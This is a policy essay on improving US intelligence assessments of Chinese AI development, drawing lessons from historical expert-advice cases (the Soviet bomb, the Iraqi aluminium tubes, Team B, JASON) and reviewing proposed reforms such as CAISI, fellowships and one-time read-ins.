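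The people best able to judge Chinese AI often work at companies that Chinese spies target. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that spies will always want American agencies' secrets, but that China's Ministry of State Security is now "looking at frontier model companies". Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports similar testimony from H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, who thinks American counterintelligence has fallen well behind the threat. An engineer who is shown a secret report may work in an office where a foreign service already has an informant.

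A leak can also do far more harm than a good outside opinion does good. If only ten people at a Chinese developer know that a training run failed, and China learns that the agency knows too, security officers there have ten suspects, and the informant could face the death penalty. An intercept is almost as easy to lose, because engineers who suspect that someone is reading their messages can change how they communicate. The agency would then lose all later reports from that source for the sake of judging one report better.

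An expert also can't forget what the report contained. A company researcher who learns that a Chinese rival has made an unlikely method work now knows it is worth trying. Even without repeating the secret, the researcher might use it to choose the company's next experiment. Competitors who hadn't seen the report could fairly complain, and the Chinese developer might notice an American company suddenly working on the same idea.

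Outside experts may also have financial conflicts of interest. Anyone who had read a secret warning about DeepSeek a week before Nvidia's shares fell could have made a lot of money. The Senate Intelligence Committee wants to bar clearance holders in the intelligence community from betting in prediction markets on non-public information they have had access to, during their service and for two years afterwards. That would address cleared experts who exploit secrets, but it wouldn't stop financial interests from biasing their judgment. An engineer with valuable shares in their employer might sincerely find a Chinese competitor's results unimpressive. Academics can have the same conflict, since AI companies fund research and hire professors as consultants.

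These arguments are strongest for raw reports from human sources and for experts who work for the developer's competitors. They are much weaker when the evidence is a published paper or the question is about general technique. An agency can deal with some conflicts of interest by choosing a different expert or by asking several experts whose interests differ.

### Secrecy or habit?

DeepSeek's case suggests that classification isn't the main obstacle, because many useful questions don't involve secrets. In December 2024, an analyst could have sent the V3 report to any machine-learning professor and asked what the $5.6 million cost figure left out, or whether the mention of R1 was important. Directive 205 allowed this because DeepSeek had published the report. The public record doesn't show whether any analyst did so.

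Most of the expertise is also public. The National Academies note that American policy since 1985 has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. Machine-learning researchers publish a great deal, and a professor's knowledge of what makes training fail does not become secret when an intelligence analyst asks for it.

A National Academies committee gives more direct evidence that agency scientists are in the habit of keeping quiet. Drawing on its members' own experience, it says these scientists hold back from taking part even at government meetings. Agencies have encouraged them to say as little as possible to outsiders. At open conferences they often have to wear name tags that say only "U.S. Government", so everyone in the room knows they work for an intelligence agency. The committee wanted them to give talks, invite outside scientists and do more unclassified research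 with universities. It was writing about science in general, before ChatGPT, and the agencies may have become more open about AI since then.

Caution is also the sensible choice for an individual analyst, so habit is only part of the explanation. Analysts can lose their clearance and career for letting a secret slip, but they will probably hear nothing about a flaw they missed because they never called a professor. To correct this, the 2008 directive told agencies to reward outreach in performance reviews, and it warned that "unnecessary or unreasonable restrictions" would leave debatable judgments unchallenged. The 2013 version contains neither passage.

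Unclassified consultation has worked on a fairly large scale. In the National Academies' *Intelligence Science and Technology Experts Group*, more than 500 scientists, engineers and doctors volunteered to answer agencies' questions. An agency sent its question through ODNI to the National Academies, whose staff put it to the volunteers. Each wrote an individual answer, and the agency received all the answers word for word within a few weeks, far less time than a clearance took. The National Academies now say the group has more than 200 experts and list it as "currently on hiatus", without saying why.

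On officials' first two questions, about a rival's ability and the capability gap, habit looks like a bigger obstacle to consulting outside experts than classification, because so much of the evidence is public. Classification matters more for hidden projects and for intent, where an expert may have nothing to comment on without the secret report. Even then, part of the problem is often technical, and the analyst may be able to separate that part from the rest.

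### Taking the secret out of a question

Suppose an informant reports that a Chinese developer is training a 500-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, connected by a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. An analyst doubts that this could work, because the two halves of the training run have to keep exchanging updates, and wants an expert's view.

Agencies already know how to remove secret details from a text. ODNI's *ICD 208* describes "sanitized text" as one way to share reports at lower levels of classification while protecting sources. The analyst could also remove secret details from a question before asking an outside expert.

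| In the secret report | In the question |
|---|---|
| The developer's name and the two cities | "A well-funded developer with two sites" |
| 1,000 kilometres | 100 to 3,000 kilometres |
| 500 billion parameters | 200 billion to 2 trillion, with 500 billion as one of several examples |
| 100 gigabits a second | Four speeds, from 10 gigabits to 10 terabits |
| "An informant says it works" | "Under what conditions would it work?" |

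The analyst would send this to several experts through an intermediary such as the National Academies. Someone who knows the secret report should check the wording first, because ranges centred on the true values would reveal those values.

An expert might start with the size of each exchange between sites. At two bytes per parameter, updates for 500 billion parameters come to a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, which takes 80 seconds to send over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If each training step takes 20 seconds of computing and the chips wait for an exchange after every step, they compute for only 20 of every 100 seconds, which is too little to be practical. But researchers have published methods in which the sites exchange updates much less often, perhaps once every 50 steps. The delay then averages 1.6 seconds a step, and the chips compute for 20 of every 21.6 seconds.

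| Speed of the link | Share of time spent computing, exchange at every step | Exchange every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 2% | 56% |
| 100 gigabits a second | 20% | 93% |
| 1 terabit a second | 71% | 99% |
| 10 terabits a second | 96% | Over 99% |

The expert would probably add that distance hardly matters, because a signal crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about five milliseconds. Less frequent exchanges may make the model learn a little less from the same data, and experts might disagree about how much less.

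Back in the secure office, the analyst reads the row for 100 gigabits. The informant's story is implausible if the sites exchange updates at every step, but quite plausible if they do so every 50 steps. The analyst can now ask the informant how often the sites exchange updates, which may not have seemed worth asking before. The experts have not learned which developer, country or kind of source prompted the question. They do learn that an agency is interested in training across several sites, but designers of AI treaties have discussed such training openly for years.

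Experts who could never get a clearance can also answer such a question. With advance coordination, the analyst could ask a Chinese citizen at an American university, though the agency would have to consider whether that person might pass the question on.

Other evidence is harder to disguise. If the agency has intercepted a log of the training run, an expert might notice that the numbers are too smooth to be real, or that the run restarted in a way that suggests faulty chips. The analyst can't ask about signs he or she hasn't noticed, and a cleaned-up summary would probably leave them out. The expert has to see the log itself, so an expedited clearance or the one-time read-ins that the Senate committee favours would help.

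## Have technical experts improved such judgments before?

An expert with access to a training log may still misread it. No agency has published a test of whether outside experts improve its judgments about foreign AI. But scientists have advised governments on foreign weapons since the 1940s, and declassified records and official inquiries show how some of that advice turned out.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

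The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb and described mid-1950 as only "remotely possible". State, Army and Air Force intelligence agreed, and so did the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb program. The CIA repeated the 1953 date on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb. Declassified documents collected by Burr (2009) show that CIA analysts were still giving that date on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

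*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes these analysts as nuclear physicists and engineers, many of whom had worked in the intelligence section of the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the American bomb. They had hoped to follow Soviet progress mainly through published papers. When Soviet secrecy made that impossible, they relied on America's own timetable and on estimates of how much uranium the Soviets had.

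Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had very little high-grade uranium ore. The United States and Britain had bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment, and a CIA report of March 1948 relied heavily on the assumption that the restrictions were working. But low-grade ore was good enough, and the Soviets were already mining it in the Urals by 1946.

The CIA had evidence that should have raised doubts. An engineer at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure can be used to extract uranium metal from ore, and nobody knew of another use for so much of it. Shipping papers showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium plant.

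The analysts knew that this much calcium could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, and they noted that the Soviets seemed to be building two large reactors. But at that rate, all the uranium the analysts thought the Soviets had would have run out in less than four years. The analysts trusted the old geological estimate and concluded that the program was going badly.

They also did not account for Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, which according to Burr saved the Soviets a year or two. And the Soviets had known since 1945 that a bomb could work, which the Americans had not known when they started.

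By the summer of 1949 the evidence had improved. A State Department note on the estimate of 1 July reported definite proof that the Soviets were producing heavy water, which one type of reactor needs to make plutonium. According to the note, they couldn't have a bomb before mid-1951 if they used only that type. It reported "not even low grade rumors" of the pure graphite that another type needs, but it didn't rule that type out. Eight weeks later the Soviets exploded a plutonium bomb, so by the note's reasoning they can't have relied on heavy-water reactors alone.

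Scientists did much better at detecting the test. On 3 September 1949 an Air Force plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on its filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all with natural causes. This time a contractor and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed samples separately, the Navy examined rainwater, and the British flew their own sampling missions. They concluded that a plutonium bomb had gone off between 27 and 30 August. Senior scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, reviewed the finding and supported it.

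The chemists had dust to analyse, while the CIA's physicists had to predict a date from little evidence. Steury suggests that the physicists, used to hard data, may have been uncomfortable with an informant's reports. He also points out that none of the roughly 80 estimates the office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. As with DeepSeek, low priority may explain the poor prediction as much as lack of skill does.

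### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes 81 millimetres in diameter, made of a high-strength aluminium alloy called 7075-T6. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them as rotors for gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at great speed to enrich it for a bomb. The Energy Department's centrifuge specialists thought the tubes were for Iraq's Nasser 81, an artillery rocket.

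The fullest public account is the WMD Commission's 2005 *Case Study*, part of the Robb–Silberman report. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) sided with the CIA, and both read almost every feature of the tubes as a sign of a nuclear program.

| Feature | How the CIA and DIA read it | Evidence against that reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | Suggested nuclear use | Fourteen countries had made rockets from it, and Iraq had declared using it in the Nasser 81 |
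| Dimensions | Similar to old centrifuge designs | Identical to those of the Nasser 81 in 1996 |
| Precision | Too fine for a rocket | Less fine than Iraq's earlier centrifuges had needed |
| Price | Up to $17.50 a tube, which seemed high | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise tube |

The CIA asked technical experts at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory to test the tubes Iraq was trying to buy. They found that the tubes could enrich uranium, but badly. A prototype centrifuge that Iraq had built before the 1991 Gulf War was four to five times as effective. To make one bomb a year, Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges built from these tubes. It was trying to buy enough tubes for at least 100,000, and the Energy Department pointed out that no country seeking a bomb had ever run that many.

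A CIA contractor then tested whether the tubes could survive the spinning, and one reached 60,000 revolutions a minute. In January 2003 further tests seemed to show that the tubes were too weak, but the CIA questioned the method and the contractor sent a "correction". The CIA took the new data as proof that the tubes could withstand 90,000 revolutions a minute, but the Energy Department didn't accept this.

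The CIA relied on the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's recognised authority on conventional weapons, for expertise on rockets. The center called it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts didn't know the dimensions of the Nasser 81, and said they had never received the report in which the Energy Department had circulated them in August 2001. Iraq had copied the Nasser 81 from an Italian rocket, and in September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

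The CIA also explained away contrary evidence. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the agency called this a cover story. The WMD Commission concluded that the centrifuge theory had become almost impossible to disprove.

In a joint estimate in October 2002, the CIA, the DIA, the NSA and the agency that interprets satellite images judged that Iraq's aluminum tubes were meant for centrifuges. The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. The estimate adopted the majority view, which gave specialists in intercepts and imagery as much say on centrifuge rotors as centrifuge experts.

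The dissent reached senior officials, but in a weakened form. One CIA paper attributed the rocket theory to "some" in the intelligence community but called the Army center the "national experts". Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* describes the Energy Department's analysts as "effectively shut out of the process". The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) says that when officials first spoke publicly about the tubes, they talked as if nobody disagreed. Secretary of State Colin Powell knew of the dispute and still made the tubes central to the case against Iraq at the United Nations, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence Iraq's Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*.

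The Energy Department also undercut its own dissent about the tubes by agreeing with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. It based this on weaker evidence, including a report of uranium purchases in Niger that turned out to rest on forged documents. Its analyst later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the main conclusion. A president who read the estimate would have seen that even the leading sceptics about the tubes believed Iraq was rebuilding the program.

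After the invasion, American inspectors found no sign of a centrifuge program since 1991 and judged that rockets best explained the tubes. They did find some oddities, such as Iraq accepting lower-quality homemade tubes for its rockets while still trying to buy precise ones abroad. But the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that the information available before the war already pointed to rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The WMD Commission agreed.

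### Team B

In 1976 a board of presidential advisers believed that the CIA was underestimating Soviet weapons. It persuaded George Bush, then the director of central intelligence, to let outsiders examine the agencies' secret data and write competing assessments. These outsiders became known as Team B, though there were three teams. Two studied the technical questions of air defence and missile accuracy, and the third studied what the Soviet Union wanted to achieve.

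In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered outside review a good idea in principle. It found that the technical teams contributed constructively, with give-and-take between them and the government's analysts. The committee didn't try to judge whose estimates were right, so its praise is more for the process than for the results.

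The committee was much harsher about the team on Soviet objectives. The team's members all came from one part of the range of opinion, which the committee thought had "predetermined" the outcome. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous and articulate opponents. Someone also leaked a garbled version to the press.

This team argued that Moscow was seeking the ability to destroy American nuclear forces in a first strike. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) concludes that even if the Soviets had been able to attack American missiles this way, they probably couldn't have gained anything politically.

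Team B's forecast for the Backfire bomber is easier to check. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built perhaps 500 by early 1984, but the Soviets had about 235 that year. The Space Review puts total production at almost 500, so Team B's figure was close to the eventual total, but Team B greatly overestimated how fast the Soviets would build the bombers.

The scholar Raymond Garthoff, quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, later judged that virtually all of the team's criticisms "proved to be wrong". The team still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits it with exposing several bad habits at the CIA, including mirror-imaging, which is assuming that an opponent thinks as you do. The 1949 estimate, with its American timetable, had a similar flaw. The team's criticism of the CIA's method was fair, but it doesn't show that the team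 was right about the Soviet Union.

### JASON

JASON is a panel of scientists, most of them academics, who have advised the American government since 1960. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes 30 to 40 members, all with top-secret clearances, who spent six weeks together each summer in California. They answered specific technical questions from government agencies by working from scientific first principles. They stayed out of policy, and they didn't think they could do useful social science. Between half and three-quarters of their studies were secret.

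Unlike most government advisers, JASON's members choose their own colleagues. In the early 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told JASON to admit three people it had picked. JASON refused because the three didn't meet its standards, and DARPA, which supplied nearly half of JASON's budget, stopped funding the group. A more senior Pentagon office then took over the funding.

JASON's best-known work is on nuclear testing. Its members studied how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, which helps catch foreign governments that cheat on a treaty. In 1995 they concluded that the United States could judge its own weapons reliable without testing them, which allowed President Clinton to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests. They also found that an electric gun the Army wanted couldn't be made small enough for a tank, and the Pentagon cancelled it.

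Most of these studies were about American technology. JASON also works for the intelligence agencies, but almost nothing about that work is public, and JASON doesn't formally track what happens after it reports. In 2021 it found no compelling evidence that a directed-energy weapon had caused a series of unexplained illnesses, according to the encyclopedia article *JASON (advisory group)*. This is one of the few public examples of JASON assessing a suspected foreign weapon, and such a finding is hard to prove right or wrong. So although JASON has an excellent reputation, outsiders can't calculate how often it judges foreign programs correctly.

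The Pentagon nearly ended the arrangement in 2019. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) explains that JASON worked under a five-year contract that let any government agency order a study. Three days before the contract expired, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for a new one without giving a reason, and offered to pay for a single study instead. According to Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019), the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American warheads, provided a contract that lasted until January 2020.

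Members of Congress from both parties protested, and in December 2019 Congress ordered the Pentagon to restore a similar arrangement, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). JASON still exists, and in May 2026 the Pentagon was looking for a contractor to organise its four meetings a year and run its secure facility (Washington Headquarters Services, *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services*, 2026).

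### When expert advice helps

| Judgment | Did the experts see the raw evidence? | Did someone choose them for their views? | Did their view reach decision-makers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the Soviet bomb | Yes, but there was little | No | Yes | Wrong by nearly four years |
| Detection of the Soviet test | Yes | No | Yes | Right |
| Energy Department on the tubes | Yes | No | Yes, as a minority view | Right, but overruled |
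| Team B on Soviet objectives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Overstated the threat |
| JASON on the electric gun | Very probably | No | Yes | Pentagon cancelled the gun |

Experts need access to the evidence, but access alone doesn't ensure good judgment. The Army's rocket analysts went wrong partly because they hadn't seen the dimensions of an Iraqi rocket that another department had on file. The CIA's physicists in 1949 and Team B both had access and still went wrong.

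How experts are chosen matters most when the evidence can be read in several ways. The chemists who analysed the dust in 1949 would probably have reached the same conclusion whatever they thought of Stalin. Prior beliefs could influence judgments of Soviet intentions far more, and a panel whose members all shared one view had nobody to point this out.

Recording a dissent is not enough to make officials consider it. The 2002 estimate included the Energy Department's view, but officials could easily ignore it because most agencies disagreed and nobody made them weigh the technical argument. It might have helped if the estimate had stated plainly that the government's main centrifuge specialists were in the minority.

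The kind of question seems to matter at least as much. The successes in the table all came from questions about an object or design that scientists could test or calculate. The failures were forecasts or judgments of intent. JASON refuses to take on either, which must help its record. For AI, this suggests that experts will be most useful for judging what a rival's model can do, and that their opinions about what Beijing wants deserve no special weight.

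These cases are a small and unusual sample, because historians and inquiries study disasters, and an expert's correction to an estimate in 1985 may still be secret.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Analysts could easily repeat the 1949 mistake. Their predecessors assumed that export controls were holding the Soviets back and judged Soviet progress by their own country's. An analyst who estimates a Chinese developer's progress from lawful chip sales and the history of American labs could go wrong in the same way, especially if distillation saves that developer as much time as spying saved the Soviets.

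Every agency agreed that the tubes could be used in centrifuges, and many analysts concluded from this that they would be. Analysts could make the same mistake with a large data centre, assuming that it is used to train frontier models because it could be, even if it is used to answer chatbot users' questions.

The comparison fails because the leading experts on AI work outside the government. The WMD Commission calls the Energy Department the government's primary repository of nuclear knowledge, and the CIA could send it a tube to test. But the people who know most about training frontier models work for a few companies, several of which want something from the government. An agency that picks its experts from those companies may unintentionally assemble a panel that leans one way, as the advisers behind Team B did more deliberately.

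A panel of academics like JASON would have fewer conflicts of interest but less practical experience. It would also struggle to attract company engineers. JASON paid $850 a day in 2004, or about $25,000 for a six-week summer, when its members could already earn ten times as much from industry. Its members tend to stay for well over a decade. This helps a nuclear panel retain useful knowledge, but machine-learning skills go out of date much sooner.

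JASON's summer schedule would be too slow for many AI questions. CAISI and UK AISI, for example, had to assess Kimi K3 within a week of its release. But with an open-weight model, JASON would have far more evidence to examine than the chemists of 1949, who had only a little dust on a filter.

Hidden AI models are harder to judge than nuclear programs, because a nuclear program usually ends in an explosion that other countries can detect. Within four weeks of the Soviet test, the president knew that the 1953 forecast was wrong. A state that secretly trains a powerful model may never do anything as easy to detect, so agencies that misjudged it would have no reason to change their experts or methods.

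## Which reforms have been proposed or adopted, and would they close the gaps?

Most of the pressure for reform has come from the highly visible surprise of DeepSeek, because agencies may never learn that they misjudged a hidden model. Many of the proposals are in two intelligence authorization bills for fiscal year 2027, one from each house of Congress. Congress passes such a bill in most years to approve the agencies' budgets and give them new instructions, but by 3 December 2026 it hadn't passed one for fiscal year 2027.

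### What is already law

The 2026 intelligence act is law because Congress attached it to the annual defence bill. Negotiators released the agreed text on 8 December 2025 and President Trump signed it ten days later, according to Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Congress could also attach the 2027 bills to the defence bill, but this year's is late. Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) puts the average delay since fiscal 1977 at 45 days after the start of the fiscal year, or mid-November. In June the House rejected the terms of debate for its version, 198 to 224.

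*Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate leaders now hope to combine the defence bill with a stopgap spending bill before government funding runs out on 11 December. Last year's timetable shows that Congress can move quickly once it has a text. But a new Congress meets on 3 January, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses.

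The Senate Intelligence Committee approved its bill by 14 votes to 3 in May. Two of the three opponents, Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich, said they voted no because the majority had cut off debate on some classified activities and because those activities worried them. Neither objected to the provisions on sharing secrets with AI companies, so those provisions have a fair chance of surviving.

Passing a law may not be enough, because the agencies may not carry it out. In the 2025 act, Congress told the Director of National Intelligence and the defence secretary to set up a working group on the lessons of the war in Ukraine. A year later the group didn't exist, and the agencies had not responded to repeated questions about it, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Joint Explanatory Statement to Accompany the Intelligence Authorization Act*. Some of the AI provisions require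 more of the agencies than setting up a working group.

### A central team

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, no one in government was clearly responsible for explaining it. In April 2025, Tim Fist proposed to Congress that NIST have a rapid-assessment team for this purpose. Such a team could have run the model, checked the reported GPU-hours and told the White House what DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure left out. All of this work uses public material, so NIST is a sensible place for it even though it holds little classified information.

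This openness is also the main drawback, because a NIST team would know little about models that a Chinese developer hasn't released. A separate team at the CIA or NSA would still have to judge those models. The two teams could easily reach different conclusions about the same company without either seeing all the evidence.

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the research group that helped to count China's data centres, has proposed a broader Techno-Economic Intelligence Center, which would follow foreign companies, investment and supply chains as well as technology. Such a centre would have had good reason to watch High-Flyer buying chips in 2021. It would also address the low priority once given to commercial targets, because its managers would have no other responsibilities.

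SCSP also wants yearly technology net assessments, which compare two rivals. Intelligence agencies normally study only the foreign side, but half the evidence needed to measure the capability gap is in American companies. Anthropic's internal model from November was well ahead of anything the company had released, so an analyst who compares only released models could misjudge the distance between the two countries' best models.

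The agencies can collect information about American companies only under strict rules, so someone else would probably have to supply the American half of the net assessments. A yearly schedule is also too slow for model scores, which change several times a year, though it suits chips, electricity and skilled staff better. The public accounts of the two 2027 bills include neither the center nor the net assessments.

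The executive branch has gone further, at least in stated policy. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, directs the intelligence agencies to prioritize, collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that could affect national security, working with the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office. The plan also calls for the Pentagon and the intelligence community to keep comparing how far American and rival security services have adopted AI.

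The plan addresses the best-supported explanation for the DeepSeek surprise, that commercial AI had low priority. But it has no funding or deadline, and it divides the work among so many bodies that it's unclear who is responsible for mistakes. Since then, the CIA has doubled its reporting on foreign technology, CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models, and the NSA has joined a public advisory on distillation. Some of that would have happened without the plan. The government hasn't published any measure of whether its judgments have improved.

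Congress has been less direct. Six of the Senate bill's 11 sections on AI deal with the agencies' own use of it, for instance in choosing military targets. The Senate Intelligence Committee asks for a plan to improve intelligence on China's activities in space between the Earth and the Moon. The director must assess current collection, identify the extra staff needed and estimate the plan's cost for each of the next five years. In its public report, the committee orders nothing like this for Chinese AI, although it might in the classified annex.

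A similar order on AI would take little effort to carry out. It would require the agencies to count the people who can understand a technical report on a new model, and it would give Congress a baseline for judging any later reform. Critics could object that Congress already asks for too many reports, and the Senate bill repeals a batch of them as unnecessary or outdated.

The NSA might become the central team by default. One section of the Senate bill would let the agency's director "correlate, evaluate, and disseminate" intelligence related to national security, which sounds much closer to all-source analysis than to intercepting signals. The NSA already runs the classified benchmark for American models and has secret information that NIST lacks, and both committees want a larger role for its Artificial Intelligence Security Center. But it would then test American developers' models, receive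 their reports and judge their foreign competitors, and few outsiders could check any of that work.

### CAISI and its British counterpart

For models that anyone can run, CAISI already does much of what Fist wanted. The weak points are its size and its independence.

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. In 2023, Britain gave £100 million to the taskforce that became UK AISI. Britain was clearly more ambitious, although the two sums aren't strictly comparable because the British money was start-up funding rather than a yearly budget.

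Britain used the money to hire senior scientists from OpenAI and Google DeepMind at well above usual civil service salaries. They still took pay cuts, but they got a large team, access to government supercomputers and early access to some companies' models. The taskforce's first advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. This gave intelligence officials and outside experts a shared forum from the start, although having them advise on a research program is much easier to arrange than having them read secret reports together.

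| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Commerce Department, which also runs chip export controls | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which doesn't run export controls |
| Main purpose | American and foreign AI abilities, security and competition | Risks from advanced AI, whoever builds it |
| Staffing | A tiny office without a permanent leader in November 2026 | A large technical staff, including recruits from leading AI companies |
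| Early funding | Up to $10 million for 2024 | £100 million for its predecessor in 2023 |
| Main threat to its independence | Staff report to the White House | Its parent department also courts investment from AI companies |

The British design looks better for attracting people and for keeping test results separate from trade policy. But UK AISI is not an assessor of foreign programs, since Chinese models are only part of its work and it has no duty to estimate what a Chinese developer is hiding. On paper, CAISI's mandate is better suited to that task.

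Both bodies also began without a statute. In 2025 each government renamed its institute and shifted its emphasis towards security without passing a law. A minister who dislikes a finding could do the same. A law that established CAISI, gave its director a fixed term and required it to publish its methods would make that harder. But the law wouldn't help much without a budget, and a government could still ignore the results.

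By contrast, moving three senior CAISI officials to the White House might make it easier for them to get a finding in front of the president, because it would give them standing that technical bodies usually lack. They would also work alongside the people who decide on chip exports. If CAISI then reported that a Chinese model was eight months behind, foreign governments would have more reason to discount the finding, and so would American companies that wanted the gap to be smaller.

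The Senate bill would put a new counterintelligence office in the Commerce Department. The office could help protect CAISI's unpublished tests and the export-control files from foreign spies. Wyden calls it a "wrongheaded and unnecessary expansion" of the intelligence community. He has a point about the risk to CAISI, which foreign developers may trust even less if intelligence officers work in the same department.

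### People who have built models

The Senate bill would address the shortage of experts mainly through a fellowship named after Ben Sasse, a former senator who served on the committee. Intelligence employees would work at technology companies, then return to their agencies with what they learned. An advantage over ordinary recruitment is that fellows already hold clearances and know how to write an assessment.

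ODNI's Public-Private Talent Exchange already lets intelligence officers work in companies and company staff work in agencies. The fellowship would add statutory backing and a focus on technology.

The fellowship program's effect depends on numbers that nobody has published. Suppose 20 fellows a year go to companies that train frontier models, and what they learn stays useful for 18 months after they return. If none left, the government would have about 30 people with recent experience at any time. That would be a big change for an office that now has one such person or none. With five fellows a year, the figure would fall to seven or eight, spread over 18 agencies.

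Some fellows would leave the agency. One who does well at OpenAI may get an offer worth several times a government salary, and the agency would then have paid to train a company's employee. Requiring fellows to serve for two or three years after the fellowship would reduce the loss but might deter the best applicants.

Companies also have reasons to keep fellows away from their most valuable work. A developer with European customers wouldn't want to explain to them why a CIA employee was helping with its next training run. Its lawyers might worry about what the fellow would later tell a rival that also deals with the agency. Fellows could easily end up on a sales or policy team, where they would learn a lot about the company but little about training models. Those who did get access to the technical work might return inclined to share their hosts' view of Chinese developers.

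The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence focuses more on tools and coordination. Its bill would "significantly" increase funding for access to frontier models and create a chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community. The post existed under the Biden administration, but not in statute, and Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reports that it is unclear whether anyone now holds it. The Senate bill would assign the same officer a review.

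A chief AI officer might get analysts the chips and models they need. But the job is to advise on how the agencies adopt AI, which doesn't require the ability to judge whether a Chinese training method would work.

### Showing secrets to outsiders

The Senate Intelligence Committee wrote in August that faster clearance decisions or one-time read-ins for leading AI developers and researchers would "dramatically enhance" America's ability to counter threats from foreign adversaries. A one-time read-in lets someone see specified secrets once, without a full clearance. For example, an engineer could review the intercepted log of a training run and give an opinion on it.

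This would help most when an analyst can't ask about the evidence without revealing something secret. It should also be much quicker to arrange than a clearance, and a professor who would refuse a clearance's lasting obligations might accept one afternoon of secrecy.

The committee's instruction is weaker than its opinion. It orders the FBI and the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates the defence against foreign spies, to draw up a strategy for briefing AI companies and researchers and hearing from them. It doesn't order anyone to grant a read-in or clear an applicant by a certain date, and unlike many of the committee's other requests, it has no deadline.

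The strategy also has a different purpose from analysis. It covers attempts to misuse American models, break into companies' networks, copy models by distillation and sabotage the supply chain. In each case, the company is either a target that needs a warning or a witness. Asking a company engineer to assess a secret report about a Chinese developer would require a further decision. The strategy might make that decision easier, because the agencies would by then know which engineers they trust.

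The committee has some experience with one-time read-ins for certain Pentagon space programs, and it values them. But those read-ins help the committee's own oversight, and members of Congress and their cleared staff are a safer audience than an engineer whose employer competes with the subject of the intelligence report. An agency could limit the risk by choosing retired researchers or academics without company ties, though they would have less recent experience.

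The 2026 act might produce a better pool of people with access to secrets. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to study whether people who left the agencies within the past five years could keep their access if they still meet the standards. The study must also cover continuous vetting, in which automated checks of records replace occasional full investigations. The report was due within 120 days, by mid-April 2026.

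Someone who left the NSA for an AI company two years ago would be very useful to call on, because they have shown that they can keep secrets and may now know how to train a large model. Their conflict of interest is as serious as any other company employee's, and critics could add that former officials already have enough advantages in selling their services to the government. So far Congress has ordered only a study.

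Under the same joint statement, ODNI, the CIA, the DIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau each had to list, by 30 April 2026, the five most harmful items their reviewers had caught in the past five years when checking manuscripts before publication. If even the worst items were trivial, the case for making a visiting academic submit papers for life would look weak, but an informant's name among them would make it a good deal stronger. The lists go to the committees, so outsiders may never learn what they contain.

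The third proposal would have the NSA's security center share intelligence and threat information with frontier developers in a three-year pilot. The center would also have to give company and university researchers a protected test-bed where they can study AI security and test models before release. The House bill would write the center into law and expand it, so some version of this proposal is more likely to pass than most of the ideas here.

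The pilot would probably improve defence more than analysis. If the NSA told Anthropic which proxy networks a Chinese developer was using, the company could search its logs and perhaps send back a list of the skills the developer was trying to copy. An analyst could use that list to judge what the next Chinese model might be good at. But some customers, especially abroad, will dislike a regular channel between their chatbot provider and an agency that intercepts communications, whatever rules govern their data.

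### Ninety days before an export licence

Officials also need assessments before they approve exports of advanced technology. The Senate committee says it knows of no formal mechanism for giving the president and Congress a full national security assessment in time. Its bill would require such an assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licenses the export of AI technology, including advanced chips, the machines that make them and the weights of American models.

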